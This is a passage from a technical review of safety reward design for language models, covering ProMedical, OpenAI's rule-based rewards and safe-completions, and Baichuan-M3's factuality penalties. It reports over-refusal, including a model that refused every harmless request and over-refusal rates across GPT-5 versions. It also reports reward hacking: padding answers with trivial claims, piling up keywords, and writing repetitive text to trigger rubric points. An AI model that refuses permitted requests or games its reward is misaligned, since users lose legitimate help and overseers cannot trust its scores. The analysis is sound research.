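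This would eventually discourage the risky doses if they pushed the average cost over the limit, whereas ProMedical's penalty stays the same however often the model gives them. But a model well within the limit can still take whichever risks add the most helpfulness, until its average cost reaches the limit. The average can also hide serious harm, because costs can be negative. With $d = 0$, three very harmless answers with a cost of −1 each offset one harmful answer with a cost of +3. The driving method of Girgis and colleagues avoids this by limiting the share of plans with a violation, so an especially safe plan can't offset a crash.

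Dai and colleagues applied their method three times to Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model, adding new attack prompts after the first round. Human evaluators found the resulting model more helpful and more harmless. Dai and colleagues also report that the adjustable multiplier balanced the two goals better than a fixed weighting.

Later work has mostly changed the kind of guarantee or how much training is needed. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes several successors. HC-RLHF replaces the limit on the average with a safety guarantee that holds with high probability, RAD constrains the distribution of costs, and SafeDPO solves the problem by supervised learning. The paper's own method makes the trade-off while the model generates its answer, without changing the model's weights. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty, as in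 ProMedical.

### How the rubrics and the benchmark were built

Geng and colleagues began with 823,703 questions from nine open medical datasets and cut them to 51,990 by removing near-duplicates and questions that were too easy or too hard. Three large models wrote the answers and Gemini 3 Pro wrote the rubrics. In each cycle, medical professionals checked 500 rubrics, and their corrections became examples for the next cycle. By the end, 96.4% of the rubrics passed expert review.

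The experts' corrections could change what counted as a violation. In one case, a user asked the model to answer as a doctor about an aunt with liver cancer. The first rubric vetoed an answer because the model disclosed that it was an AI. The experts reversed the rule, making the disclosure safe and impersonating a doctor a violation. A lexicographic order would have enforced the mistaken rule as strictly as the corrected one.

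GPT-4.1 then checked the answers against the rubrics. About 64% of its errors were false alarms and 34% were missed violations. Geng and colleagues used this data to train a reward model that takes a question, an answer and one criterion at a time, so it can evaluate safety separately from completeness. They then used the reward model to train Qwen3-8B on another 10,000 questions.

The benchmark has 795 cases that were kept out of training. Two licensed physicians with at least five years of practice judged each case independently, and a third, senior physician settled disagreements. Each case took about half an hour. Agreement was high, with a weighted kappa of 0.88, where 1 would be perfect. Of the answer pairs drawn from these cases, 3,625 test proficiency, 1,650 test excellence and only 230 test safety.

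### Results and conflicting figures

The reward model's ability to detect violations is the best-documented result:

| Model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| ProMedical reward model (Qwen3) | 91.5% | 86.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 81.5% | 76.3% |
| GPT-5 | 79.2% | 73.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 66.4% | 63.8% |

When ProMedical's reward model reported a violation, it was right 91.5% of the time. It found 86.8% of the real violations and missed about one in eight, and the model in training is not penalized for a violation the reward model misses. The comparison favors ProMedical a little, because its reward model learned from rubrics built by the same process as the benchmark's.

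In the main table, the reward model's accuracy on the 230 safety pairs is 87.39% and GPT-5's is 77.39%. But an appendix reports 77.39% for the reward model and describes this as comparable to GPT-5. Both figures correspond to whole numbers of pairs (201 and 178), so neither can be ruled out by arithmetic. The higher figure is probably right, since a second table repeats it, and the lower one looks like GPT-5's result copied into the wrong place. However, the caption of the appendix's chart also describes the two models as level, which would fit the lower figure.

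Geng and colleagues' main result is that training improved Qwen3-8B by 22.3% in overall accuracy and 21.7% in safety compliance. These figures seem to come from the main table, which measures how well models grade other models' answers, when they should describe the trained model's own answers. In that table, the reward model scores 86.55% overall and 87.39% on safety pairs, while untrained Qwen3-8B scores 64.30% and 65.64%. The differences, 22.25 and 21.75 percentage points, match the reported gains to within rounding. The only table of scores for trained policies gives ProMedical 76.39% overall and has no row for the untrained model. The trained policy did beat models trained with other reward signals, both on the paper's own benchmark and on HealthBench, but the size of its improvement in safety is uncertain.

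Two experiments in the appendix compare the veto with softer scoring. Replacing the veto in the reward model with a linear penalty lowered the model's safety score from 90.26% to 82.65%. A policy trained on a plain weighted sum scored 81.50% on safety, compared with 90.26% for ProMedical, but scored slightly higher on proficiency (91.20% compared with 90.85%). Geng and colleagues report that the policy under the softer penalty wrote excessively long answers to make up for safety deductions.

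There are good reasons to distrust the exact figures:

- In the main table, 90.26% is the reward model's accuracy on proficiency pairs. Its safety scores there are 87.39% for pairs and 88.50% for single answers.
- The trained policy has exactly the same scores for proficiency, excellence and safety as the reward model, to two decimal places. One of them writes answers and the other grades them, so this can hardly be a coincidence.
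- ProMedical's training reward is itself a linear penalty. A "soft" version of it would differ only in the size of $\lambda$, and neither value is published.

The result agrees in direction with the small Doctor-R1 experiment, in which violations became more common without the veto, but ProMedical's figures can't show how large the effect is.

In an appendix experiment, Geng and colleagues used the strict lexicographic ranking to pick the better answer in each pair, then trained a policy on those pairs with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which needs no numerical reward. This policy scored 85.10% on safety, below the 90.26% reported for GRPO with the penalty. DPO learned from a fixed set of answers by other models, while GRPO scored the policy's own answers as it changed, so we can't separate the effect of the ranking from that of the training method. The main table also lists the 90.26%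 under another heading.

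## Multiplying helpfulness by safety in OpenAI's safe-completions

In ProMedical's reward, the worst safe answer gets 0 and every violation subtracts points, so a model loses little by refusing a risky question. When a reward penalizes harm heavily and barely rewards usefulness, refusing is the easiest way to score well. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes an extreme case at OpenAI. After its first round of training on human safety labels, a chat model got a perfect safety score but refused every harmless request in the evaluation.

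The reward model learned to score a refusal almost as high as a helpful answer because its training data held three times as many examples of good refusals as of bad ones. People had ranked several answers to each request, but only a third of the rankings for harmless requests included a bad refusal. Safety data made up only 1% of the training set. To fix this, Mu and colleagues put a refusal among the poor answers to every harmless request.

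Over-refusal is declining a request that the model could have answered safely. OpenAI has published two reward designs meant to reduce it. The first, from 2024, grades refusals by explicit rules. OpenAI introduced the second, safe-completions, with GPT-5 in August 2025. It multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score.

### Rule-based rewards

Mu and colleagues break the grading down into propositions, which are yes-or-no statements about an answer, such as whether it contains a short apology, refuses, or criticizes the user. A grader model estimates the probability that each one is true. Rules then sort the answers into ranks, and the order depends on the request:

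- If the model should refuse, the ideal answer is a brief apology and a refusal. A refusal that lectures the user ranks lower, and an answer with the forbidden content ranks last.
- If the request is harmless, the ideal answer complies, and a refusal is unacceptable.

The total reward is a sum,

$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{help}} + \sum_i w_i \phi_i,$$

where $R_{\text{help}}$ comes from an ordinary reward model trained on helpfulness, each $\phi_i$ is the probability of a proposition or a rank, and $w_i$ is its weight. Mu and colleagues fitted the weights to data. They generated four answers of known rank for each of about 6,700 requests. For every pair in which answer $a$ ranks above answer $b$, they minimized

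$$\max(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{total}}(b) - R_{\text{total}}(a)).$$

This loss is zero only when the better answer scores at least one point higher than the worse one. If an ideal refusal scores 2.0 and a lecturing one 1.5, the loss is 0.5 and the weights keep changing. With three ranks, a perfect fit would put the best answer at least two points above the worst. But a perfect fit isn't guaranteed, so the order is a statistical tendency, unlike ProMedical's dominance condition. Mu and colleagues checked the order on held-out answers.

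They also tried hand-set weights of 1 for an ideal answer, ⅓ for one with stylistic flaws, −⅓ for an unacceptable one, and −1 for forbidden content. These weights generally produced more over-refusal than the fitted ones.

Research team members then compared three models without knowing which was which. The corrected model is the one trained on human safety labels.

| Training | Answers without forbidden content | Harmless requests not refused |
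|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| With human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

Training with the rules recovered most of the helpfulness lost with the human labels, but gave up some safety. The difference in safety is clearer on 790 unsafe requests from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, where about 4% of the rule-trained model's answers contained forbidden content, compared with 0.2% with human labels and 31% with helpfulness data alone. Mu and colleagues prefer the rule-based version because it has the best F1 score, a kind of average that here counts over-refusal and unsafe content equally, but someone who ranks safety first might choose the human labels.

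The result also depended on the grader. The smallest grader judged only 44% of propositions correctly, and the largest judged 94% correctly. With a weak grader, the model mostly learned to refuse, and over-refusal fell with larger graders.

### Judging the answer instead of the request

Rule-based rewards still depend on first deciding whether a request should be answered. Yuan and colleagues argue that this makes a model brittle, and give the example of a technical question about setting off fireworks from a distance. OpenAI's o3, which learned safety through refusal training, answered in full when the question was worded like an engineering exercise, but refused a blunter request for the same information. The question is dual-use, meaning that an answer could serve a legitimate or harmful purpose, and its wording is weak evidence of which.

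Safe-completion training has two stages. In the first, the model learns from examples to choose between a direct answer, a general answer that leaves out dangerous detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. In the second, reinforcement learning scores the final answer, without its reasoning, on two scales from 0 to 1:

- Safety, $s$, is 1 if the answer fully complies with OpenAI's content policy and 0 for "severe or definitive violations". Values in between are for borderline violations of low severity.
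- Helpfulness, $h$, is high if the answer helps in either of two ways. Direct help does what the user asked. Indirect help serves the user's wider goals and well-being, for instance through safe alternatives or a well-reasoned refusal.

The reward is the product:

$$r = h \cdot s.$$

OpenAI also changed the policy that defines $s$. For illicit behaviour, $s$ now depends on whether the answer would make a harmful act materially easier, rather than on whether the user was seeking instructions for wrongdoing. A broad overview of how thieves steal cars is now acceptable, but a working procedure isn't. The model should still refuse anyone who states a wish to do harm, even if the information is general.

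### Where a gate and a penalty disagree

Suppose a model writes four answers to the fireworks question. The table gives them invented but plausible scores and compares the product with a reward that subtracts a penalty, $h - \lambda(1-s)$, at two values of $\lambda$.

| Answer | $h$ | $s$ | $h \cdot s$ | Penalty, $\lambda = 1.2$ | Penalty, $\lambda = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | −0.20 | −3.00 |
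| Partial answer, slightly too detailed | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.46 | −0.10 |
| Refusal with useful alternatives | 0.4 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Bare refusal | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The smaller penalty gives the same order as the product, as would any penalty between 0.95 and 1.5 with these scores. The larger penalty moves the bare refusal above the partial answer, and a penalty of only 0.5 would give the full instructions a reward of 0.5, more than either refusal. The product doesn't require finding a penalty of the right size, because it removes a share of whatever the answer would have earned, so a safety score of 0.8 always reduces the reward by 20%.

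The difference matters more after normalization. OpenAI's paper doesn't depend on GRPO, but suppose these four answers form a GRPO group. With the larger penalty, the bare refusal gets an advantage of +0.52 and the partial answer +0.41, so training reinforces both and favours the refusal. With the product, the partial answer gets +1.31, the bare refusal −0.86 and the full instructions −1.07, so training discourages the refusal almost as strongly as the full instructions.

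A designer who prefers addition can penalize refusals directly. *When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026) does so for models that handle images and text and can ask clarifying questions before they answer. Its reward is

$$w_s R_{\text{safe}} + w_h R_{\text{help}} - w_o R_{\text{over}} + w_e R_{\text{eff}},$$

where $R_{\text{over}}$ is 1 if the model refused a harmless request and $R_{\text{eff}}$ favours asking fewer questions. When the weights on safety and over-refusal were similar, the model swung between refusing too much and complying with unsafe requests, so the final design makes the safety weight much larger. That need not bring over-refusal back. Among safe answers to one harmless question, the safety term is the same for all, and the other terms decide. But $R_{\text{over}}$ works only on requests already known to be harmless, and the product needs no such label.

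### What the product leaves unpunished

The main advantage of multiplying helpfulness by safety is that an answer that fully violates the policy earns 0, however helpful it is. But a completely useless refusal also earns 0, so it ties with the most dangerous answer, and the dominance condition fails for the worst safe answers. OpenAI presumably accepts this because a reward that encouraged bare refusals would defeat the purpose of safe-completions.

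The lack of negative rewards also gives the model less reason to avoid risky answers. Suppose it can offer alternatives for a reward of 0.4, or attempt a fuller answer that earns 0.9 if it stays within the policy and 0 if it doesn't. The attempt earns more on average whenever the chance of a violation is below 56%. If a violation instead subtracted 1.2 from the reward, the limit would be 42%. With multiplication, if the model's only safe option were a bare refusal at 0.05, the limit would rise to 94%.

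Indirect helpfulness therefore matters for safety as well as politeness. When a good refusal earns 0.4 instead of 0.05, the model forgoes more reward by risking an unsafe answer. If the helpfulness grader scored safe alternatives too low, the same formula would push the model to take that risk.

Because the two scores are multiplied, a mild violation can also earn more than full compliance. The partial answer in the table earns more than the fully compliant refusal, although it contains detail that the policy discourages. An answer with a safety score of 0.5 would still earn more than the refusal if its helpfulness were 0.9. Yuan and colleagues describe the aim as maximizing helpfulness while "strictly adhering" to the safety policy, but their formula is strict only at $s = 0$, where the reward is zero however helpful the answer is. Above that, more helpfulness can make up for less safety,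 at a rate that depends on both scores. Whether this is a fault depends on what counts as borderline, since the tradeoff is easier to accept for a general remark about fireworks than for a drug dose that is probably right.

All violations with a safety score of 0 earn the same reward, so a definite but limited policy breach is penalized as heavily as instructions for a mass-casualty weapon. Yuan and colleagues say that more severe violations receive stronger penalties, but this is true only until the score reaches 0. Doctor-R1's reward is also flat below its threshold.

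The safety score is also narrower here than in the medical systems. It measures compliance with policies on illicit behaviour, sexual content, hate and sensitive information, so it might not catch the advice to take ibuprofen with warfarin. The designer of a medical model could use the same formula, but would need a safety score that detects clinical errors.

### The comparison with refusal training

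In a controlled comparison, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, one with refusal training and the other with safe-completions, and kept the architecture, the amount of safety training and the other data the same. They also compared two released models, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in general ability as well.

The test set had about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use, two-thirds of them about illicit behaviour. Each model answered every prompt four times. A reasoning model labelled each answer safe or unsafe, sorted the prompts by apparent intent, and rated the safe answers for helpfulness from 1 to 4.

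In the controlled comparison, safe-completions improved safety on dual-use prompts and left it about the same on benign and malicious ones. Helpfulness rose slightly on benign and dual-use prompts and by more than a point on malicious ones. Much of the gain on malicious prompts probably comes from the rating scale, which gives a bare refusal 1 point, safety education 2 and useful alternatives 3. Safe-completion training teaches the model to replace bare refusals with safety education and alternatives. The method was slightly less safe on malicious prompts about illicit behaviour, the largest category, though Yuan and colleagues think these extra failures were mostly minor.

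The gains were larger between the released models. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones, and it was more helpful for every kind of intent. Some of this may be because GPT-5 Thinking is a more capable model.

The remaining violations were also less severe. On 620 prompts about biological risk, a grader rated the harm as moderate or high in 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers, compared with 42.7% for o3. Adding many trivial violations would also lower this share, but GPT-5 Thinking was safer overall on this set. In the controlled comparison on the same prompts, safety was equal and helpfulness was about half a point higher.

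Violations became less severe even though the reward treats all full violations alike. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the model has learned to redirect or generalize, so it tends to give less concrete detail when it does violate the policy. The graded scores for borderline answers may have taught it this, because they rise as an answer moves from a full violation toward a safe response.

Human reviewers provided a partly independent check by comparing answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. Three to five reviewers made each comparison, without seeing OpenAI's policy or the models' names.

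| Model | Answers rated safe | More helpful of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled: refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled: safe-completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

The share of answers that reviewers called clearly unsafe fell by 33% in the controlled comparison and by 50% between the released models. Reviewers also usually chose safe-completions when asked which answer better balanced helpfulness and safety.

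This is much better evidence than Doctor-R1 or ProMedical offers for its veto. The samples are large, one comparison controls for the model, and people outside the project agree with the automatic grader. The evidence supports safe-completions as a whole, but it doesn't show how much multiplication itself contributed, because the controlled versions differ in their training examples as well as their reward, and neither was trained with a subtracted penalty in place of the product.

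### Safe answers in independent tests

OpenAI's approach assumes that a general answer to a risky question is usually safe. In *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption on 115 tasks. Each task has a benign, a dual-use and a malicious version, plus four rewordings of the dual-use version. They scored answers much as OpenAI does, by multiplying helpfulness by a safety score of 0 or 1.

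General answers that stayed on the risky topic were unsafe surprisingly often. Even without a procedure, they could reveal a useful mechanism or weak point. Answers that changed the request into a safer task and gave concrete help with it were unsafe much less often. This suggests that a safety grader shouldn't reward an answer just for being vague. In the fireworks example, a checklist for hiring a licensed professional may be both safer and more useful than a general account of firing circuits.

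GPT-5.4 had the highest average score of the 20 models, at 0.56, though it may have had some advantage from having written the prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite followed at 0.50, and the average across all models was 0.42. A perfect score isn't realistic, because models can give little safe help with malicious requests. GPT-5.4 scored 0.63 on dual-use requests alone. When a model answered both the benign and dual-use versions of a request safely, its score was only 0.04 lower on the dual-use version, so most of the shortfall came from unsafe answers and little from excessive caution.

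Results with images were much weaker. In *DUAL-Bench* (2025), a test of models that take both images and text, the GPT-5 family had the highest average rate of safe completions, at only 7.9%. The best single model, GPT-5-Nano, reached 12.9%, but small changes to the input made its behaviour unstable.

### Over-refusal in later models

OpenAI has kept at least the name and aim of safe-completions. Its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published with GPT-5.2, describes the safety measures as largely unchanged. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) gives the results of ordinary safety tests under the heading "Safe Completions". These documents don't establish whether training still uses the exact product of helpfulness and safety.

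The main measure in that chapter, the safe completion rate, is less demanding than its name suggests. It checks that an answer contains nothing the policy forbids, so a bare refusal passes. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) called a nearly identical measure "not_unsafe". OpenAI tests over-refusal separately, and the results for biology cover five models:

| Model | Severe-risk requests answered safely | Dual-use requests answered safely | Harmless requests not refused |
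|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 90.0% | 92.1% | 84.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 96.1% | 95.5% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 95.8% | 92.6% | 91.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.3% | 91.1% | 98.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.8% | 97.0% | 97.8% |

At every step in this table, safety and over-refusal rose or fell together. GPT-5.4 was safer than its predecessor but refused three in ten harmless requests. The next two models refused far fewer but were slightly less safe. GPT-6 Astra was safer again but refused about one more harmless request per hundred. All three figures improved over the whole period, so safety can improve without more over-refusal, but the conflict between them was still there two years after rule-based rewards. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra improved on both safety and over-refusal in its broader tests.

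OpenAI also trained GPT-6 Astra with stricter boundaries that it can switch on for accounts that look risky. The model then refuses most of the dual-use cybersecurity help it would normally give. Safe-completions had moved away from judging the person asking, and this brings back some of that judgement, though it is now based on more than the wording of one request.

Other developers also face a conflict between helpfulness and safety. Reflection's safety training for its Beam model mixes harmful, harmless and ambiguous requests so that the model can't do well by always refusing. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), increasing the size of the model that teaches Beam its safety behaviour from 100 to 501 billion parameters, with the same data and method, cut over-refusal by 48.7% and lowered the pass rate on harmful requests by 3.1%.

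*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) attributes over-refusal partly to giving the reasoning and the final answer the same reward, which can teach a model to stop thinking as soon as a topic looks dangerous. It uses separate, competing rewards so that the model explores risky interpretations in its reasoning but must still give a safe final answer. The resulting model refused fewer harmless requests than models with ordinary safety training.

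A model's overall refusal rate doesn't show how well it distinguishes dangerous requests from harmless ones. If half of all requests are dangerous, a model that refuses half at random has the same refusal rate as one that refuses only the dangerous ones. *RefusalBench* (2026), which tested 19 leading models on questions from biological research, therefore also reports Youden's J, the refusal rate on risky requests minus the rate on harmless ones. The random model would score 0 and the selective model would score 1.

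## Weighting errors by clinical importance in Baichuan-M3 and RadHiera

OpenAI's safety score gives every definite violation a 0, and Doctor-R1 gives every unsafe turn the same −1. The rewards in Baichuan-M3 and RadHiera are meant to grade errors within a tier, penalizing a false statement about the diagnosis more than a false detail that nobody will act on. Baichuan-M3 is a medical model that the Chinese company Baichuan released in early 2026. RadHiera, first posted in November 2025 under the name RadFlow, is a method for training models that write radiology reports.

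### Splitting an answer into claims

For health advice, Baichuan-M3's reward has two parts, a task reward and a penalty for false claims. The task reward comes from a rubric whose criteria have weights from −10 to +10. A judge model decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and a formula rescales the total to lie between 0 and 1. *Baichuan-M3* (Dou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the previous model had learned to satisfy the common criteria and then added rarer clinical details to gain the last few points, which made it more likely to invent something.

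The factuality check has three steps:

1. A small model splits the answer into claims that each state one fact. "Ibuprofen eases knee pain and is safe with warfarin" becomes two claims.
2. A search agent looks for evidence on each claim in clinical guidelines and other medical sources.
3. The agent labels the claim supported, refuted or uncertain. In training, an uncertain claim counts as fully false.

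Serious errors can be missed before any weighting starts. The small model finds only 72.8% of the claims that GPT-5 finds in the same answers, and a false claim that it misses receives no penalty. The system also reuses earlier verdicts on claims with a similar meaning to reduce the number of searches. Dou and colleagues acknowledge that it can treat two claims as the same when they differ slightly in dose. They rely on a later step to correct this, but that step also groups claims by similarity, so it could make the same mistake.

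### Diluting the share of false claims

The simplest factuality penalty is the share of claims that are false:

$$R = R_{\text{task}} - \alpha \, \frac{N_{\text{false}}}{N_{\text{total}}}.$$

Suppose an answer about the sore knee makes ten claims and two are false. One is that ibuprofen is safe with warfarin, and the other gives the wrong year for ibuprofen's first sale. The share of false claims is 20%. If the model adds ten true but useless claims, such as that the knee is a joint, the share drops to 10%, and if it adds thirty, the share drops to 5%. Adding thirty therefore cuts the penalty by three-quarters, although the patient still gets the same dangerous advice.

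Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, found this weakness in popular measures of factual precision, whose scores rise when a text contains more obvious or repeated claims. To fix this, they score only claims that are both distinct and informative. A fixed deduction for each error, as in the psychiatric interviews of Schmidgall and colleagues, also prevents dilution.

Rewarding coverage also encourages padding. In *Quark Medical Alignment*, an Alibaba project, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) saw models write long, repetitive answers to trigger more of the rubric's criteria. The team added a score for the amount of key information per unit of length. They also capped the points for important and bonus items at twice the points for essential ones, so an answer can't make up for missing essentials with extras.

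### Weighting the claims

Dou and colleagues first group claims that mean the same thing and keep one from each group. Then they give each remaining claim $k$ a weight $w_k$ and replace the simple share with

$$R_{\text{fact}} = -\frac{\sum_k w_k f_k}{\sum_k w_k},$$

where $f_k$ is 1 if the claim is refuted or uncertain and 0 if it is supported. (The published formula also has a tiny constant in the denominator to prevent division by zero.)

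The aim is to make errors in "core diagnostic statements" cost much more than errors in marginal ones. Suppose the claim about warfarin has a weight of 0.9, the date has 0.3, and the eight true claims have 0.6 each, for a total of 6.0:

| False claims in the answer | Penalty by simple share | Weighted penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Warfarin and date | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Warfarin only | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Date only | 0.10 | 0.05 |

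With the weights, the model gains three times as much from correcting the drug interaction as from correcting the date, whereas the unweighted share rewards both corrections equally.

But those weights assume that the system can tell which claim is important, and the published rule for calculating them doesn't measure importance. A language model turns each claim and each sentence of the answer into a vector, and the weight is the claim's highest similarity to any sentence:

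$$w_k = \max_j \cos(c_k, s_j).$$

Every claim comes from a sentence in the answer, so nearly all claims should have fairly high weights, and a claim that fills a whole sentence will have one of the highest. If the model gives the date in its own short sentence and mentions warfarin in the middle of a long sentence about exercises, the date could easily get the larger weight. The formula does not take into account the diagnosis, the patient or the possible harm.

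This also weakens the protection against dilution. Grouping removes repeated claims, but thirty different trivial claims still count as thirty. They would reduce the penalty in the example from 0.20 to 0.08 if each had a weight of 0.3, and to about 0.04 if each had a weight of 0.9, which is more likely for short separate sentences. That is slightly below the 0.05 under the simple share. The weighted denominator therefore neutralizes padding only if it is repetitive or gets a very low weight, a narrower effect than Dou and colleagues describe.

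### Switching the penalty on gradually

A strong factuality penalty can also make a model too cautious. Early in training, the model gets many things wrong, so every additional claim risks a penalty. Suppose a full diagnosis scores 0.70 on the task with a false-claim share of 30%, while a vague answer scores 0.45 with no false claims. With $\alpha = 1$, the full diagnosis receives a reward of 0.40 and the vague answer 0.45. Training then favours vague answers, and the model gets less practice at the reasoning that would make its diagnoses more accurate.

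Baichuan-M3 avoids this by making the penalty depend on the task reward. The total is

$$R = R_{\text{task}} + \lambda \, R_{\text{fact}}, \qquad \lambda = \sigma\big(50\,(R_{\text{task}} - 0.85)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped function from the Bradley–Terry model. The penalty is almost off when the task reward is below 0.75 and almost fully on above 0.95. In the example, the full attempt now gets 0.70 and easily beats the vague answer.

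This puts competence ahead of factuality for part of training, the reverse of the order ProMedical enforces. An answer with a task reward of 0.70 would lose less than 0.001 even if every claim in it were false. The rubric may still penalize some of those errors, but the factuality check has practically no effect.

The switch responds to each answer's own score and not to how long training has lasted. On a difficult question, answers may stay below 0.75 until the end of training, so the model may never feel the penalty on the questions where it knows least. The switch can also make a better answer earn less. Here are the totals for answers with weighted false-claim shares of 5% and 20%:

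| Task reward | Strength of penalty, $\lambda$ | Total with 5% false | Total with 20% false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.80 |

With 5% false claims, a higher task score always raises the reward. With 20%, an answer that scores 0.80 on the task receives a higher reward than one that scores 0.95, so the model could raise its reward by leaving out something the rubric asks for. This reversal occurs when the weighted share of false claims exceeds 8%. The average rates in Baichuan's tests are lower, so the reversal should affect only unusually inaccurate answers, but these most need correcting.

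The same mechanism can cancel part of a rubric penalty. Suppose an answer has a task reward of 0.93 and a full factuality penalty of 0.15, for a total of about 0.78. If it also violates a safety criterion worth 0.20, its task reward drops to 0.73 and the factuality penalty disappears, so the safety violation lowers the total by only 0.05, to 0.73.

Even at full strength, the penalty doesn't meet the dominance condition. An answer that scores 0.95 on the task and contains only the warfarin error gets about 0.80 after the penalty, which is still higher than an error-free answer at 0.78.

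A simpler way to phase in a penalty is to tie its weight to the training step. In *Beyond N-grams*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write radiology reports, using a reward that initially scores wording, medical terms and format. Over about 9,000 steps, the reward shifts 90% of its weight to a judge that grades accuracy, relevance and completeness. Unlike Baichuan's switch, this schedule eventually applies the judge to every answer, including bad ones.

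One report from the early phase of training described diffuse opacities in the lungs but also stated that the lungs were clear. Wang and colleagues attribute this to reward hacking by piling up medical terms. That is plausible, because their formula gives a capped bonus for each listed keyword in the report, whether or not it fits the image. Later reports were coherent. On RaTEScore, which measures accuracy about medical entities, the best schedule scored 0.544, compared with 0.525 for fixed equal weights. All five schedules tested beat the fixed weights, though by small margins.

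### What happened to the error rate

Dou and colleagues measured false claims on HealthBench answers, using GPT-5 to extract the claims and fresh searches to check them:

| Model | HealthBench score | Refuted claims | Uncertain claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-M2 | 60.1 | 5.73% | 5.43% |
| Baichuan-M3 without the factuality reward | 66.2 | 4.68% | 3.64% |
| Baichuan-M3 | 65.1 | 2.45% | 2.07% |
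| GPT-5.2-High | 63.3 | 2.37% | 2.78% |

The factuality reward cut refuted claims by 48% and uncertain ones by 43%, but lowered average quality by about one point. In an answer with 40 claims, this means about one refuted claim instead of nearly two. Baichuan also reports a 2.6% hallucination rate for M3 Plus, a version that links each conclusion to a passage in a source paper, according to TMTPost's *Baichuan Intelligence Launches Medical AI Model M3 Plus with “Evidence Anchoring” Technology* (2026).

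These are large improvements, but the rates count the wrong year and the drug interaction equally. The combined hallucination rate of 3.5% gives a refuted claim a weight of 1 and an uncertain one 0.5, so the weights reflect the checker's certainty but not how dangerous the claim would be. The rate is also divided by the number of claims, so padding answers with true claims would lower it. The results therefore don't show whether serious errors fell as much as trivial ones, and Dou and colleagues list rare high-risk errors among the remaining problems.

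A separate experiment compared three rewards from the same starting point. Without a factuality penalty, the HealthBench score reached about 0.68, but the hallucination rate rose to 8%. A constant penalty based on the simple share reduced hallucinations but made the answers much worse. The full design cut hallucinations to about 3.5% and kept the score near 0.665. These results support the worry about strong penalties, but they don't separate the effects of the claim weights and the switch, because the full design adds both. The switch alone may well explain most of the benefit, since the claim weights measure importance so poorly.

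Dou and colleagues also probed the model's knowledge to check whether its false claims matched what it appeared to believe. After factuality training, 44.9% of refuted claims matched, a higher share than before. They conclude that the remaining hallucinations are mostly honest errors, although 44.9% is less than half. The training seems to have worked mainly by stopping the model from contradicting what it already knew, but honest errors would harm a patient just as much.

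### Penalties for single turns in a consultation

Baichuan-M3 uses a different graded penalty when it interviews patients. A judge scores the whole consultation, and a checker looks for violations in each turn. A turn $j$ with a violation gets a factor $\gamma_j$ between 0 and 1. If it contains several violations, only the most severe counts. The advantage is

$$A_j = \frac{\gamma_j R - \mu}{\sigma_R},$$

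where $R$ is the score of the whole consultation, and $\mu$ and $\sigma_R$ are the group's mean and standard deviation before any penalties.

Leaving the penalties out of the mean and standard deviation solves a problem in Doctor-R1. Suppose four consultations score 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and one turn in the best consultation has its score multiplied by 0.1. That turn's advantage is about −5.1, whereas the lowest possible value in ordinary GRPO with a group of four is −1.73. The other turns keep their advantages, so the model can still learn which consultation was better. The penalty also works when every consultation in the group contains a violation.

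The grading becomes harsher as the model improves. In the same group, a mild violation with a factor of 0.9 would lower the advantage of a turn in the best consultation from +1.34 to +0.63, so training would still reinforce it. Later in training, if scores cluster around 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.02, the same factor would give a turn in an average consultation an advantage of −4. Dou and colleagues intend this, so that the model fixes severe problems first and style afterwards.

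Baichuan-M3 gives repeating a question as an example of a severe violation, with a factor of about 0.1, while rigid phrasing gets about 0.9. It mentions safety risks as another kind of violation but gives no factor for them. In its ablation, which also concerns repetition, a penalty on the whole consultation reduced repeated questions but made the interview much less logical. Penalties on single turns reduced repetition without this problem.

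Baichuan's own interview benchmark, where GPT-4.1 checks whether the model covered key clinical points, comes closest to measuring serious omissions. On the part about warning signs and urgent risks, Baichuan-M3 scored 75.8, the next-best model 48.3 and experienced physicians 40.1. A checklist favours whoever asks the largest number of relevant questions, and physicians may skip some they consider unnecessary. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the penalties.

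### Dangerous findings in radiology reports

In radiology, severity is easier to define because a report mostly names conditions from a limited list. The findings section describes what is visible in the image, and the impression gives the conclusion. RadHiera gives extra weight to errors about critical conditions in the impression, whether the model misses a condition or overstates one. It also penalizes an impression that the findings don't support.

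A severity-weighted F1 score illustrates the idea, although it isn't RadHiera's own formula. Let $H$ be the total weight of the conditions the report gets right, $M$ the weight of those it misses and $X$ the weight of those it invents:

$$F = \frac{2H}{2H + M + X}.$$

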